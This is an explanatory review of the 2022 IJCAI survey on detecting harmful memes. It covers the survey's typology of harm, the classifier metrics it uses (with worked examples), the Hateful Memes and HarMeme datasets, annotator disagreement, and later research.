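# "Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes: A Survey" (IJCAI 2022): its typology, datasets and methods, and what later work did with them

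## What the survey is and how meme classifiers are scored

*Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes* surveys research on software that detects harmful memes, which are pictures with text on them that could harm a person, an organization, a community or society. It appeared in July 2022 in the survey track of the 31st International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, pages 5597 to 5606). Social media companies ban many kinds of harmful content, and researchers had built detectors for text, images and audio, but most detectors handled only one of these. Memes are multimodal, which means they combine more than one kind of content, in this case image and text.

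Ten researchers working in six countries wrote the survey. Shivam Sharma, the first author, was at IIIT-Delhi and Wipro AI Labs in India, and Md. Shad Akhtar and Tanmoy Chakraborty were also at IIIT-Delhi. Hamed Firooz and Alon Halevy were at Facebook AI in the United States. The rest were at Sofia University, the University of Padova, Sapienza University of Rome, the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates. The survey is part of Tanbih, a QCRI project that aims to limit the impact of fake news, propaganda and media bias by making readers aware of what they are reading. According to QCRI's *A Research Paper is Accepted at IJCAI-2022*, a team from the institute took part, though the published version gives a QCRI address only for Firoj Alam. The May 2022 preprint also lists Preslav Nakov there.

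The paper has no statement of who did what, so Alam's own contribution is unclear. Alam is the second author, lists QCRI as affiliation, and uses a personal GitHub account to host the list of resources cited in the survey for more detail.

Nine of the survey's ten authors (all but Halevy) had also co-written at least one of the meme datasets it covers. In its *Call for Papers*, IJCAI-ECAI 2022 required at least one author to have a significant record on the topic, but warned against a significant bias towards the authors' own work.

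### Memes and harmful memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a melody or a catchphrase, that spreads from person to person by imitation. The survey takes its definition of an internet meme from a book by the communication scholar Limor Shifman, whose article *Memes in a Digital World* (2013) sets out much the same idea. Shifman defines an internet meme as a group of digital items that share features of content, form or stance. The makers of these items were aware of the others in the group, and many users pass the items on, imitate them and change them. Stance is the position a maker takes towards the text and its audience, for instance sincere or mocking.

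So for Shifman a single picture is one member of a meme. Detection research uses the word more loosely, to mean one image file with words on it. The classifier usually gets that file without the related images that give it part of its meaning, and much of the difficulty in this field comes from that missing context.

The survey defines a harmful meme as an image with embedded text that has the potential to harm an individual, an organization, a community or society in general. The wording follows *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets* (Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) almost exactly. That paper introduced the HarMeme dataset, and five of the survey's authors worked on it. The harms it lists include mental abuse, defamation, emotional disturbance and damage to property. A harmful meme can target anyone, including a news channel whose reputation it damages, whereas a hateful meme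 has to attack people over an attribute such as religion or sex. Hateful memes are therefore a subset of harmful ones.

"Potential" is a broad criterion, since almost any joke about a politician could do that politician some damage. The survey keeps this looser wording, but Pramanick and colleagues instructed their annotators, the people who assign the labels, to count a meme as harmful only if its intent, open or implicit, was to cause harm.

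A meme can be harmful even when its image and text are each harmless. In an invented example, a photograph of a sloth asleep on a branch has the caption "Thank you to the night nurses at St Anne's, always hard at work." The photograph is harmless and the caption alone is a compliment, but together they imply that the nurses sleep through their shifts, which could hurt both the nurses and the hospital. If the photograph showed a ward at night instead, the same caption would be a compliment.

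Facebook AI's contest report, *hateful memes challenge winners*, has a similar example, with the text "Look how many people love you" over an empty desert. In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) show a political meme that they class as very harmful to Donald Trump, though its picture and text are harmless separately. A program given only the words or only the picture has no sound basis for flagging memes like these.

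### How the survey proceeds

Sharma and colleagues begin with a typology that divides harmful memes into six types (hate, offensive content, propaganda, harassment or cyberbullying, violence, and self-inflicted harm), with sub-types under them. They review the research on each type, note where they found none, and collect the detection results in one table. Two short sections then cover how memes spread when users repackage a familiar template for a harmful purpose, or translate and adapt it for another culture. The survey next lists eight challenges, including disagreement among annotators, small datasets, and memes that change faster than the detectors. It ends with six directions for research, including finer labels and counter-memes that answer harmful ones.

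Sharma and colleagues describe their work as based on "a systematic analysis of recent literature". A systematic review normally includes a search protocol, which lists the databases, search terms and years covered, and the rule for keeping or dropping a paper. The survey has none. *Toxic Memes* (2024), a later survey on a related topic, follows PRISMA, a standard set of guidelines for reporting such searches. The missing protocol matters most for the negative findings. Sharma and colleagues report finding no work specifically on detecting violent memes and none on memes about self-inflicted harm, but readers can't tell how thoroughly they searched.

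The format partly explains why the survey doesn't list its databases and search terms. IJCAI-ECAI 2022 asked for a "synthetic survey" with a personal stance on the topic, allowed six pages of main text at submission, and refused supplementary material. There was still room for two sentences on how the papers were found.

### From picture to label

Most of the classifiers in the survey that use both image and text share a basic design. Software first reads the words off the picture. An image encoder, a neural network usually pretrained on a very large collection of pictures, then turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for the words. Similar pictures get similar lists, as do similar sentences. In MOMENTA, the detection system of Pramanick and colleagues, the main image list and the main text list each hold 512 numbers. A step called fusion then combines the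 two lists. A final layer turns the result into a score, say between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the meme harmful if the score is at or above a threshold, such as 0.5, and harmless otherwise.

The network learns from memes that annotators have labelled. A training algorithm compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. Researchers then measure performance on a test set of memes kept out of training.

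Whether a classifier can catch the sloth meme depends largely on fusion, the way it combines image and text. The simplest version, late fusion, runs one classifier on the image and another on the text and averages their scores. If the photograph and the sentence each score 0.1, the average is 0.1 and the meme passes, whatever the relation between the two. Another method joins the lists of numbers representing the image and the text end to end and feeds them to a small network, which can at least in principle learn that a sleeping animal under praise for hard work is an insult. MOMENTA adds attention, a mechanism that sets how heavily the image and the text count for each meme.

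Many newer systems use a vision-language model, a large model that takes images and text as input and produces text. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026) describes a system that guides the model with a graph of the steps people may take in designing a harmful meme. These systems still output a label, and they are scored in the same way as earlier ones.

In binary classification, the system gives each meme one of two labels, such as harmful or harmless. In multi-class classification, it picks exactly one label from a longer list, such as HarMeme's very harmful, partially harmful and harmless. In multi-label classification, it can assign any number of labels, so a meme can be labelled both misogynistic and violent. Sharma and colleagues want more multi-class and multi-label classification, because the label "hateful" alone is not specific enough for a meme that is also violent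 and misogynistic.

The survey's abstract describes the datasets that existed in 2022 as mostly multi-class, but the body twice describes the work as mostly binary. The body is the better guide, since 14 of the 19 entries in the survey's results table include a binary task. Even when a dataset has finer labels, researchers often discard them. For example, *PrismAgent* (2026), a zero-shot system (one not trained on labelled examples of the task), merges HarMeme's two harmful levels into one so that its scores can be compared with those of earlier work.

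### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has 100 memes, of which 35 are harmful. A classifier flags 40, and 25 of those are harmful. It has therefore raised 15 false alarms, missed 10 harmful memes, and let through 50 harmless ones.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (25 + 50) / 100, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are harmful: 25 / 40 = 0.625. Recall is the share of harmful memes that the classifier flagged: 25 / 35 = 0.714. A moderator with a queue to clear cares about precision, and somebody whom a missed meme targets cares about recall. F1 puts the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

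F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.667

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier must do well on both to get a high F1.

Two strategies that involve no detection are useful for comparison. The last column gives macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Macro-F1 |
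|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 75% | 0.625 | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| Label everything harmless | 65% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.394 |
| Label everything harmful | 35% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.259 |

In this example, labelling every meme harmless detects no harmful ones but still scores 65% accuracy, ten points below a classifier that detects some. The proportions are close to those of HarMeme, where 1,249 of 3,544 memes (35%) are harmful. Pramanick and colleagues report that the same strategy scores 64.76% accuracy on HarMeme and a macro-F1 of 39.30 (on a scale of 100), and they consider macro-F1 the more relevant measure when the classes are unequal. Accuracy is still used as a headline figure. *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* leads with an accuracy of 81.1%, which is hard to judge without knowing the share of harmful memes in the test data.

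F1 can also be misleading. Flagging every meme gives an F1 of 0.519 (bottom row), so the classifier's 0.667 is only 0.148 above that baseline.

Besides F1 for the harmful class and macro-F1, researchers report weighted F1, which averages the classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, and micro-F1, which pools all the decisions and equals accuracy in a task like this one. The example classifier scores 0.667, 0.733, 0.753 and 0.75 on these four measures for the same predictions. Sharma and colleagues note that their results table mixes micro, macro and weighted versions, so a gap of a few points between two studies in it may come from the different formulas.

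Precision also depends on how common harmful memes are. HarMeme's 35% is high because the dataset was built by searching for harmful memes. If only 1 meme in 100 were harmful, and the example classifier kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would fall from 0.625 to about 0.03. Out of 10,000 memes, it would flag about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,285 harmless ones.

### AUROC

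All the figures so far depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the classifier flag more memes, so recall rises or stays level and precision usually drops. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless memes wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful meme higher than a random harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and chance gives 0.5.

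For example, if a classifier gives three harmful memes scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless meme. The harmful meme has the higher score in four of them (0.9 is higher than both harmless scores, while 0.6 and 0.3 are higher only than 0.2), so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.667. The top entry in Facebook AI's contest reached an AUROC of 0.8450, meaning it ranked a hateful meme above a non-hateful one about 85% of the time.

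Because AUROC compares one harmful meme with one harmless meme at a time, it does not change just because harmful memes become rarer. This makes it convenient for comparing systems but less informative about how they would perform in deployment. The classifier that overwhelmed moderators with false alarms when 1 in 100 memes was harmful would have the same AUROC as before. A good AUROC also does not determine where a platform should set the threshold. The survey's results table has separate columns for AUROC, accuracy and F1, but most studies have entries in only one or two of them, so many rows cannot be compared directly.

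## Deciding what counts as a harmful meme

Annotators can use the survey's definition to decide whether a meme is harmful, but not what kind of harm to record. Sharma and colleagues' typology, which has six numbered kinds of harm, is meant to help with that second decision. The last column below gives the number of studies listed under each kind in the survey's results table.

| Type | How the survey describes it | Studies listed |
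|---|---|---|
| Hate | Attacks on a protected group, with sub-types for racist memes and for misogynistic or sexist ones | 7 |
| Offensive | Rude content that aims to upset or embarrass people | 4 |
| Propaganda | No definition; memes that promote xenophobia, antisemitism or anti-feminism, or recruit for violent racist movements | 4 |
| Harassment and cyberbullying | Bullying, which also counts as harassment if it is about race, religion, sex, disability or a similar attribute | 2 |
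| Violence | Deliberate force or power, actual or threatened, against oneself or others, with a high likelihood of injury, death or psychological harm | 0 |
| Self-inflicted harm | Self-injury, eating disorders, suicide and similar behaviour | 0 |

A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute that hate-speech rules cover, such as race, religion, sex or disability. The other two of the 19 studies, the HarMeme and MOMENTA papers, deal with harm in general.

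The survey lists two studies under cyberbullying. One uses Instagram pictures and the comments below them, and the other detects troll memes in Tamil. Neither is really about bullying memes, and the survey's text accordingly reports no significant effort to detect cyberbullying in memes.

The survey further divides racist memes into those about physical appearance, such as pictures that mock the skin tone of Aboriginal Australians, and those about ethnicity, such as the antisemitic images that spread from the message board 4chan. Misogynistic and sexist memes objectify women, call them names or stereotype their roles. The survey has no sub-types for religion or disability because it covers only the two forms of hate it describes as most common in memes.

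The survey's diagram of the typology includes categories that the text does not discuss. *Toxic Memes*, a review by Delfina Martinez Pandiani and two colleagues published in a journal in 2025, lists them, including doxing (publishing someone's private information), identity attack, insult, sexual aggression, and a single category for extremism, terrorism and organized crime. The diagram also has a seventh type, exploitation, which the text does not discuss at all and which covers adult sexual services, child sexual abuse material and scams.

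The diagram also marks the boxes for neglected types of meme, but its caption and the text give different meanings for the marks. According to the caption, grey means that the authors found neither memes nor research. The text describes the grey boxes with dotted outlines as types that are prominent on social media and easy to find with a search engine. So a reader can't always tell whether researchers ignored a type of meme or had few examples to study.

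### Where the types overlap

Some of the survey's types of harm overlap. Suppose one meme mocks a named pupil for her disability and another mocks her for failing her driving test. Both are cyberbullying. Under the survey's definitions, the disability meme is also both harassment and hate because it concerns a protected attribute. The driving-test meme is neither. The attribute therefore separates hate from ordinary bullying, and the term "harassment" adds nothing. The definition of violence also includes violence against oneself, which is the subject of the sixth type.

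Sharma and colleagues exclude misinformation, meaning false claims in general, because it is not always harmful. They also exclude disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false, because they think it already covers most of their sub-types, such as hate and violence.

Neither reason is convincing. The survey's definition requires only the potential to harm, and a meme promoting a fake cure for COVID-19 has that potential. In a paper from the same month as the survey's preprint, Nandi, Alam and Nakov (2022), two of whom co-wrote the survey, give fake cures and vaccine rumours as examples of harmful content. Filing hate under disinformation is also odd, because a slur is not a false claim. And if overlap were a reason to drop a type, the survey should drop propaganda too, since it describes propaganda mostly through racist, antisemitic and anti-feminist memes that would also count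 as hate.

The omission leaves no obvious place in the survey's typology for a conspiracy meme with HarMeme's target label "society", which covers memes that promote conspiracies or hate crimes.

### The typology it departs from

The survey names three earlier schemes as inspiration and discusses one of them, *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020). That paper, from Sentropy Technologies, draws on the published rules of six platforms, a United Nations human rights treaty, and advice from civil society groups and health experts. It divides harmful content into four top-level types: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm, and exploitation. Misinformation and extremism fall under ideological harm.

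Banko and colleagues list what counts and what doesn't for each class. Comparing an ethnic group to insects is an identity attack, but saying that a religion should cease to exist is not, because the target is an institution rather than its followers. They advise against building definitions on subjective adjectives such as "hateful" or "toxic", which annotators interpret differently. They also separate behaviours that call for different responses. In most countries child sexual abuse material must be reported to law enforcement, whereas an insult that uses sexual words is unlikely to have legal consequences.

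The survey keeps many of these class names but leaves out the lists. It also adds "offensive", the sort of adjective that Banko and colleagues warn about. This is understandable, because a survey has to describe datasets in the terms their makers chose, and several of those datasets use "offensive" as their label. But the resulting typology is more useful for organizing the literature than for instructing annotators.

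### One meme, several answers

Pramanick and colleagues show why they wanted a category wider than hate with a meme that compares ABC, CNN and other American news networks to China, implying that the networks censor heavily. They call the meme harmful to the networks but neither hateful nor offensive. Sharma and Chakraborty, who co-wrote the survey, repeat the example and the judgment in *Dissecting Harmful Memes on Social Media* (2023).

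The meme is clearly harmful under the survey's definition, because the networks are organizations and an accusation of censorship could damage their reputation. It isn't hateful, because a news network is not a protected group. Whether it is offensive is less clear. Pramanick and colleagues say that offensive memes typically mock or bully, and the comparison could count as mockery.

The meme's type is harder to determine. It does not fit hate, violence or self-inflicted harm, and bullying hardly applies to a television company. Propaganda is the remaining option because smearing is a recognized propaganda technique, but the survey's examples of propaganda are nothing like this meme. Two of the survey's authors therefore use a meme to explain harmfulness that does not clearly fit any type in the typology.

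Banko and colleagues would not class a meme accusing a network of censorship as hate or harassment, because they exclude attacks on institutions. It could still be misinformation, but only if the accusation is false or misleading. HarMeme's guidelines describe harmful memes as exposing vices and allegations based on "verified or unfounded claims", so even an accurate meme of this kind could be harmful, provided the annotator thought its maker meant to do damage.

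### For and against a broad category

The best argument for a broad definition is that hate is only part of what people want moderators to catch. A rule against hate would not cover a meme that encourages suicide or promotes a fake medicine. It would also not cover the sloth meme about the night nurses, since nurses are not a protected group. Banko and colleagues concluded from the platforms' rules that harmful content covers more than many researchers may have realized.

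One objection is that "harmful" is a vague term. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) notes that platforms and scholars understand and measure harmful content differently. *DISARM* (Sharma, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022), which shares some authors with the survey, concedes that harm is "an extremely subjective phenomenon", because what harms one person may not bother another.

The more serious objection is that HarMeme's definition of harm could include ordinary political speech. Under its guidelines, a harmful meme typically attacks celebrities or well-known organizations to expose their professional conduct, and harm can take the form of political satire. Journalists and satirists also expose the conduct of powerful people.

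The dataset behind DISARM records the target of each harmful meme in Harm-P, a collection of memes about US politics. The most frequent targets are Joe Biden (333 times), Donald Trump (285), the Democratic Party (184), Barack Obama (142) and the Republican Party (130). The five most frequently targeted communities, which include Mexicans and Muslims, are targeted 36 times in total. Politicians are expected to dominate a collection like this, but a classifier trained on it learns what counts as harmful mainly from attacks on people in power.

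*Read as You See* (2025) contrasts Harm-P, which counts potential harm to any target, with the usual focus on society or vulnerable groups. It also finds that the labels in one of the datasets it uses are heavily skewed towards calling memes harmful if they may hurt Trump's public image. *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents* (2024) describes a system whose written guidance for one dataset treats memes about sensitive social, political or cultural issues as more likely to be harmful. This may well help a system match the labels, but it makes satire suspect because of its topic.

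Narrower classes with written exceptions protect political speech better. Banko and colleagues do not count mockery of celebrities and other prominent people as insult. But their insult class covers only participants in the conversation, so the sloth meme would usually not count as an insult either. "Harmful" seems useful as a heading for research, but too loose to be a platform's only reason for removing a post.

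### More than one label

Overlapping types cause less trouble if a meme can have several labels. Banko and colleagues designed their classes to allow this. They class a threat to shoot someone that includes a racial slur as both an identity attack and a threat of violence, but a threat to shoot up a school as only a threat of violence. The survey's call for multi-label classification follows the same reasoning. Its abstract also criticizes existing datasets for not covering the range of emotion in memes.

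Some datasets already had more detailed labels. One version of Facebook's hateful memes dataset labels which protected group a meme attacks and which of seven types of attack it uses, including slurs, mockery and incitement to violence. MAMI, a set of 10,000 memes for detecting misogyny, has separate labels for shaming, stereotyping, objectification and violence. A platform could use such labels to treat a threat more severely than a stereotype.

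Adding more labels doesn't make any one label clearer. Two annotators who disagree about whether a meme is offensive will still disagree if "offensive" is one of ten labels. Classifiers also tend to score lower as the labels get finer.

### Intent, and whether memes do harm

Sharma and colleagues define a harmful meme by its potential to cause harm and an offensive one by its maker's intent, which is often impossible to tell from the picture. They cite Poe's law, which says that without some sign of the author's intent, people cannot reliably tell a parody of extremism from real extremism. They add that people use satire to resist bigotry, while extremists use it to take over online discussions. It is also hard to tell committed white supremacists from people who merely join in.

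A neo-Nazi might post an antisemitic cartoon to recruit followers, and a history teacher might post the same file to explain how such propaganda works. A classifier that sees only the file must give both posts the same score. Banko and colleagues exempt educational discussion of hate speech, and also slurs that members of a group use among themselves, but a moderator can apply those exceptions only by seeing the surrounding post and often knowing who posted it. The survey recommends adding information such as tags and user profiles, which would help with some of these cases.

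The survey leaves open the separate question of whether harmful memes actually cause harm. It raises questions about how far "hate jokes" help normalize extremism, what happens when they move from fringe sites to the mainstream, and how the public reacts to them. Its closest evidence of an effect is probably a two-wave panel study of young adults by Florian Arendt and colleagues (2019), which it cites for the claim that seeing self-harm images on social media can put vulnerable users at risk. Those images are pictures of self-injury, though, not specifically memes.

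*Toxic Memes* gathers a longer list of possible effects from other fields, including psychological distress, changed election outcomes and physical violence. It presents them as potential risks and does not estimate how often memes cause them. The labels in datasets such as HarMeme do not measure this frequency either, because they record what annotators think a meme could do or was meant to do. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly predicts the annotators' judgments, which nobody has checked against injuries, lost reputations or changed opinions.

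### A second attempt at the typology

*Toxic Memes* uses a much larger search to revise the survey's scheme. The search, run in March 2024 on Scopus and Web of Science, was for computer science papers that contained "meme" and at least one of eight words such as "toxic", "hateful" or "propaganda". Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 158, of which the 2022 survey had covered 19. Nearly half of the 158 were about hateful memes.

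"Detecting and Understanding Harmful Memes" makes three main criticisms of the earlier typology. The typology leaves out disinformation and fake quotations, and it places doxing under hate although doxing targets individuals rather than protected groups. The third criticism, which the survey treats as the most serious, is that the typology mixes kinds of toxicity, such as hate, with techniques, such as identity attack, that can be used for several kinds.

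The survey's taxonomy treats harmful or abusive content as one branch of a broad class of unethical memes. It groups disinformation and propaganda under opinion manipulation. The survey acknowledges that no strict hierarchy can capture the overlaps between categories, and adds a Venn diagram to show them.

More usefully, the survey describes a meme along three dimensions. The target is whom it attacks: an individual, an organization, a community or society. The intent is to harm or abuse, to disinform, or to exploit. The tactic is how the meme does this, for example by using a slur or a propaganda technique, or by casting someone as a villain. The news-network meme is much easier to describe in these terms. Its target is an organization and its tactic is a smear, and two people could agree on both while disagreeing about whether it is harmful. Intent is the weak dimension, because the survey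 found no research on specific toxic intents.

### Targets and roles

Several of the people who wrote the survey were already working on targets and tactics. In the DISARM project, Sharma and colleagues framed the task as deciding whether a given meme attacks a given person or group. One of their example memes accuses the Clintons and the Democrats of getting relatives into government posts. It also mentions Donald Trump and the White House, but harmlessly.

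The system first finds candidate targets by recognizing names in the text and faces in the picture. It then searches the web for the meme's text and takes the title and first paragraph of the top result as background. A neural network uses this background, the candidate's name, the meme's text and the image to predict whether the meme attacks that candidate.

DISARM reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 when the candidates had appeared in its training data, and 0.64 when they had not. The best competing system scored 0.76 in the first test, and a different one scored 0.51 in the second. On the unfamiliar candidates, DISARM's precision for harmful targets was only 0.36, so almost two-thirds of the targets it flagged were wrong, and that test had only 16 harmful cases. Still, knowing the target would let a platform apply different rules to presidents and private citizens, which it couldn't do with only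 a "harmful" label.

A related task is to identify which people or groups a meme portrays as heroes, villains or victims. Sharma, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Findings of the CONSTRAINT 2022 Shared Task*, released about 7,000 memes for a contest on this task. Alam took part with Nandi and colleagues. The best entry reached a macro-F1 of 0.57, according to Sharma and Chakraborty, and a later system by some of the organizers improved on that by about one point.

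In *IRON-Meme*, Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues (2026) argue that these three roles are too narrow because they are all moral. Many political memes portray opponents as stupid, ugly or unsuccessful rather than evil. Their scheme adds roles for intellect (sage and fool), looks (charmer and monster) and power (winner and loser). It also records whether the meme treats a group as "us" or "them".

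They applied it to 1,110 political memes, and 59% had negative roles. The pattern depended heavily on where the memes came from. Of the 140 cases in which women appeared as losers, 136 came from the MAMI dataset, which was built to study misogyny. In memes from a feminist Reddit forum, women never appeared as losers and were mostly victims. A negative role does not necessarily make a meme harmful, since a meme can cast a polluting company as the villain without doing anything a moderator should stop.

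### Datasets for the missing types

Later work has added the most on cyberbullying. *Toxic Memes* lists MultiBully (2022), a dataset of 5,854 memes in Hindi and English that annotators marked as bullying or not. It also lists an extension that explains the labels by highlighting words and parts of the image. The definition of cyberbullying used with the extension refers to characteristics such as race and gender, so the category still overlaps with hate.

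Work on self-harm memes came later. *Toxic Memes* reported no papers on them up to March 2024, although it could have missed some because its eight search words did not include "suicide" or "self-harm". In *FigSIM*, Chen and Carrotte (2026) then introduced the first dataset for fine-grained analysis of suicide memes, with 1,049 memes labelled for severity and figurative language. The 16 models they tested tended to underestimate the more severe memes, especially figurative ones, where mistakes arguably matter most.

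Suicide memes are also hard to place in a typology of harm, because some of them express the poster's own distress. Banko and colleagues want systems to detect self-harm content partly so that somebody can offer help. A classifier that only decides what to remove would not serve that purpose.

None of the 34 datasets in *Toxic Memes* is dedicated to violence, though some datasets label it. MAMI has a violence label, and *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) makes violence one of five classes of harmful content, excluding memes that mention violent events without endorsing them. *MemeSense* (2025) goes beyond the survey's definition, which requires text. Its 484 memes, in 15 categories of harm, are implicitly harmful or have no text on the image.

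None of the 34 datasets is devoted to extremism, eating disorders or scams, and FigSIM doesn't cover them either. Child sexual abuse material differs because most countries forbid it and require people to report it, so researchers could hardly collect and share it as they do other memes.

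## Collecting and labelling memes

A classifier learns to recognise harm from its training memes, so how researchers collect and label them limits what it can detect. Facebook AI built one of the two best-known datasets in the survey by recreating memes with stock photographs, while the HarMeme team built the other from real memes on the web.

### Hateful Memes

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, filtered more than a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States down to 162,000 distinct memes. Annotators kept only memes in English and removed those with slurs, because a slur makes a meme hateful by its text alone. They also removed content such as suicide, terrorism and calls to violence, which left about 46,000 candidates. Because of these exclusions, the dataset could be of little use for studying the types of harm that the survey identifies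 as neglected.

For each candidate, annotators searched the Getty Images library for a photograph that would preserve the meme's meaning, then put the original text on it. Facebook could legally share the results, though they are reconstructions and not the files people had posted. Three annotators rated each one as hateful, not hateful or unsure. Specialists settled serious disagreements, and the team discarded any meme on which the specialists also disagreed.

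The annotators then made harmless versions of the hateful memes by changing only the picture or only the text. Kiela and colleagues call these "benign confounders". In their example, a compliment about how someone smells is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a real compliment over a picture of roses. Keeping the skunk and changing the text to a remark about skunks also removes the insult. A classifier that uses only the text must give the compliment the same score over either picture, so it gets one of the two memes wrong.

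The finished dataset has exactly 10,000 memes. Half the test set is hateful, with 40% being memes for which annotators found both kinds of harmless version and 10% being memes that are hateful through the picture or text alone. The rest of the test set consists of harmless versions (40%) and ordinary harmless memes (10%).

Contestants in the Hateful Memes Challenge only had to classify each meme as hateful or not. Sharma and colleagues wrongly write that the challenge aimed to identify which protected category a meme attacks and how it attacks. Kiela and colleagues did sort the hateful memes in their development set, a small sample for tuning classifiers, into nine protected categories and a dozen types of attack, but only to analyse the data. Race or ethnicity came up in 47% of these memes and religion in 39%. Predicting the category and type of attack became a task in a 2021 contest at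 the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, which Sharma and colleagues correctly credit with new labels later in the same paragraph.

### HarMeme

To collect memes that people had actually shared, Pramanick and colleagues searched mainly Google Images, with phrases such as "COVID Vaccine Memes" and "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes", and added pictures from public Instagram groups. They collected 5,027 memes and removed 1,483 duplicates, which left 3,544. They rejected memes that were unreadable, contained only text or only a picture, or used any language other than English. They also rejected cartoons because they are hard for software to analyse, which probably makes the dataset easier to classify than memes from a real feed.

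Fifteen annotators, including linguists and language-processing researchers, worked in five groups of three. Each meme took an annotator about 8.5 minutes. The labels come in two stages:

- **Harm:** very harmful, partially harmful or harmless.
- **Target, for harmful memes only:** an individual, an organization, a community, or society as a whole.

The annotators first practised on 200 memes. In the final round, a majority vote decided each label, and a fourth annotator joined when agreement was low.

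Pramanick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.67 can mean that two annotators disagree about roughly one meme in seven. Suppose each calls 35% of memes harmful. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on 54.5% of memes (0.35² + 0.65²). If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.67.

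HarMeme's annotators agreed little in the practice round, with a kappa of only 0.295 for harm and 0.373 for target. Kappa rose to 0.695 and 0.797 in the final round, which suggests that the annotators learned a shared convention for "harmful" during training. (The three pairs of annotators listed for harm average 0.713, so one of the figures may be an error.) Hateful Memes had a kappa of 0.672, similar to HarMeme's final score for harm.

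### Four smaller datasets

Harm-P applies HarMeme's approach to about 3,000 memes on US politics. MultiOFF contains memes from Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram labelled for offensive content, according to *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025).

The third dataset has 950 memes from Facebook, labelled for propaganda techniques such as name-calling, and a meme can have several labels. The dataset's makers used it for a contest at SemEval-2021, part of an annual series of language-processing competitions. Contestants looked for the techniques in a meme's text alone or in its text and image together.

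TamilMemes has labels for whether a meme is trolling. Some of its memes mix languages, which the HarMeme team had ruled out.

### Disagreement between annotators

Sharma and colleagues list subjective labels among the main challenges. They cite the MultiOFF dataset, whose creators noticed that untrained annotators marked memes as offensive just because their own feelings were hurt. They also report that crowd workers correctly identified only 23% of a set of 59 ambiguous misogynistic memes, while experts reached 77% agreement.

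In *Benchmark dataset of memes with text transcriptions*, Gasparini, Rizzi and colleagues (2021) had three experts label a large collection. They then kept 800 memes on which all three agreed, half of them misogynistic, so expert agreement was 100% by design. Sixty crowd workers then labelled the same memes, three workers per meme, without a definition of misogyny.

The experts and the crowd labelled 59 of the 800 memes differently. In 45 of these cases (76%), only the experts judged the meme misogynistic, and in the other 14 (24%), only the crowd did. The two percentages in the survey therefore show the direction of the disagreements, not accuracy or agreement.

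The survey misread the study's numbers, which show that the crowd's labels matched the experts' on 741 of the 800 memes (93%). That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the selection had already removed every meme on which the experts disagreed. Even among the remaining memes, the three crowd workers were unanimous on only 554, as Gasparini and colleagues add in the 2022 version. Annotator disagreement is a real problem, but the survey chose a poor example of it.

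People from different countries also label memes differently. *AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bui and colleagues in which annotators from five countries agreed on labels only 74% of the time. Agreement between American and Indian annotators was 67%.

More training for annotators would not resolve this disagreement, because people in two countries can each apply their own norms consistently. A dataset can at least record it. Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2025), in *MAMITA*, had both experts and 232 crowd workers label 1,880 Italian memes, partly so that researchers could study how perceptions of misogyny vary between annotators. Most datasets still reduce the votes to one label, so a classifier can't learn from that label which memes people disagreed about.

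### Small samples and search terms

The survey also criticises the datasets for using small samples and for searching one platform by keyword, which over-represents typical memes. In HarMeme, for example, a search for memes about Trump not wearing a mask will find many that attack him. Pramanick and colleagues warn that frequent words such as "president", "trump", "obama" and "china" can bias a classifier, which may learn to treat a name as a sign of harm.

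Gasparini and colleagues looked for misogynistic memes on anti-feminist forums and under hashtags such as #girlfriend, then used the same websites and keywords to find harmless ones. This makes a meme's topic a weaker clue to its label. The paired examples in the Hateful Memes dataset weaken that clue further, but its memes are artificial.

Keyword searches remain common. *MEMEWEAVER* (2026) describes a 2025 dataset of English and Spanish memes collected through 250 Google Images queries about sexism. About 66% of the memes are sexist. Newer datasets are often slightly larger than HarMeme. PrideMM, a 2024 collection on the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, has 5,063 memes according to *Learn Before You Judge* (2026).

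### Access to platforms

Researchers can study only the posts they can access. Sharma and colleagues say that people can spread racist memes through secure chats on WhatsApp, and that anonymity on social networks makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. Facebook AI had an advantage because its researchers could start with a million of the company's own images.

Researchers who don't work for a platform have to find their own ways to collect memes. For *ArPoMeme*, Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues (2026) wanted Arabic political memes from Facebook, but its limits on bulk downloads kept them from collecting the images directly, so they wrote a program that logged in, moved through photo albums with keyboard commands and took a screenshot of each picture. This produced about 7,300 usable memes. They labelled each meme's politics according to how its page described itself, for example as leftist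 or Islamist, so annotators didn't have to guess the ideology.

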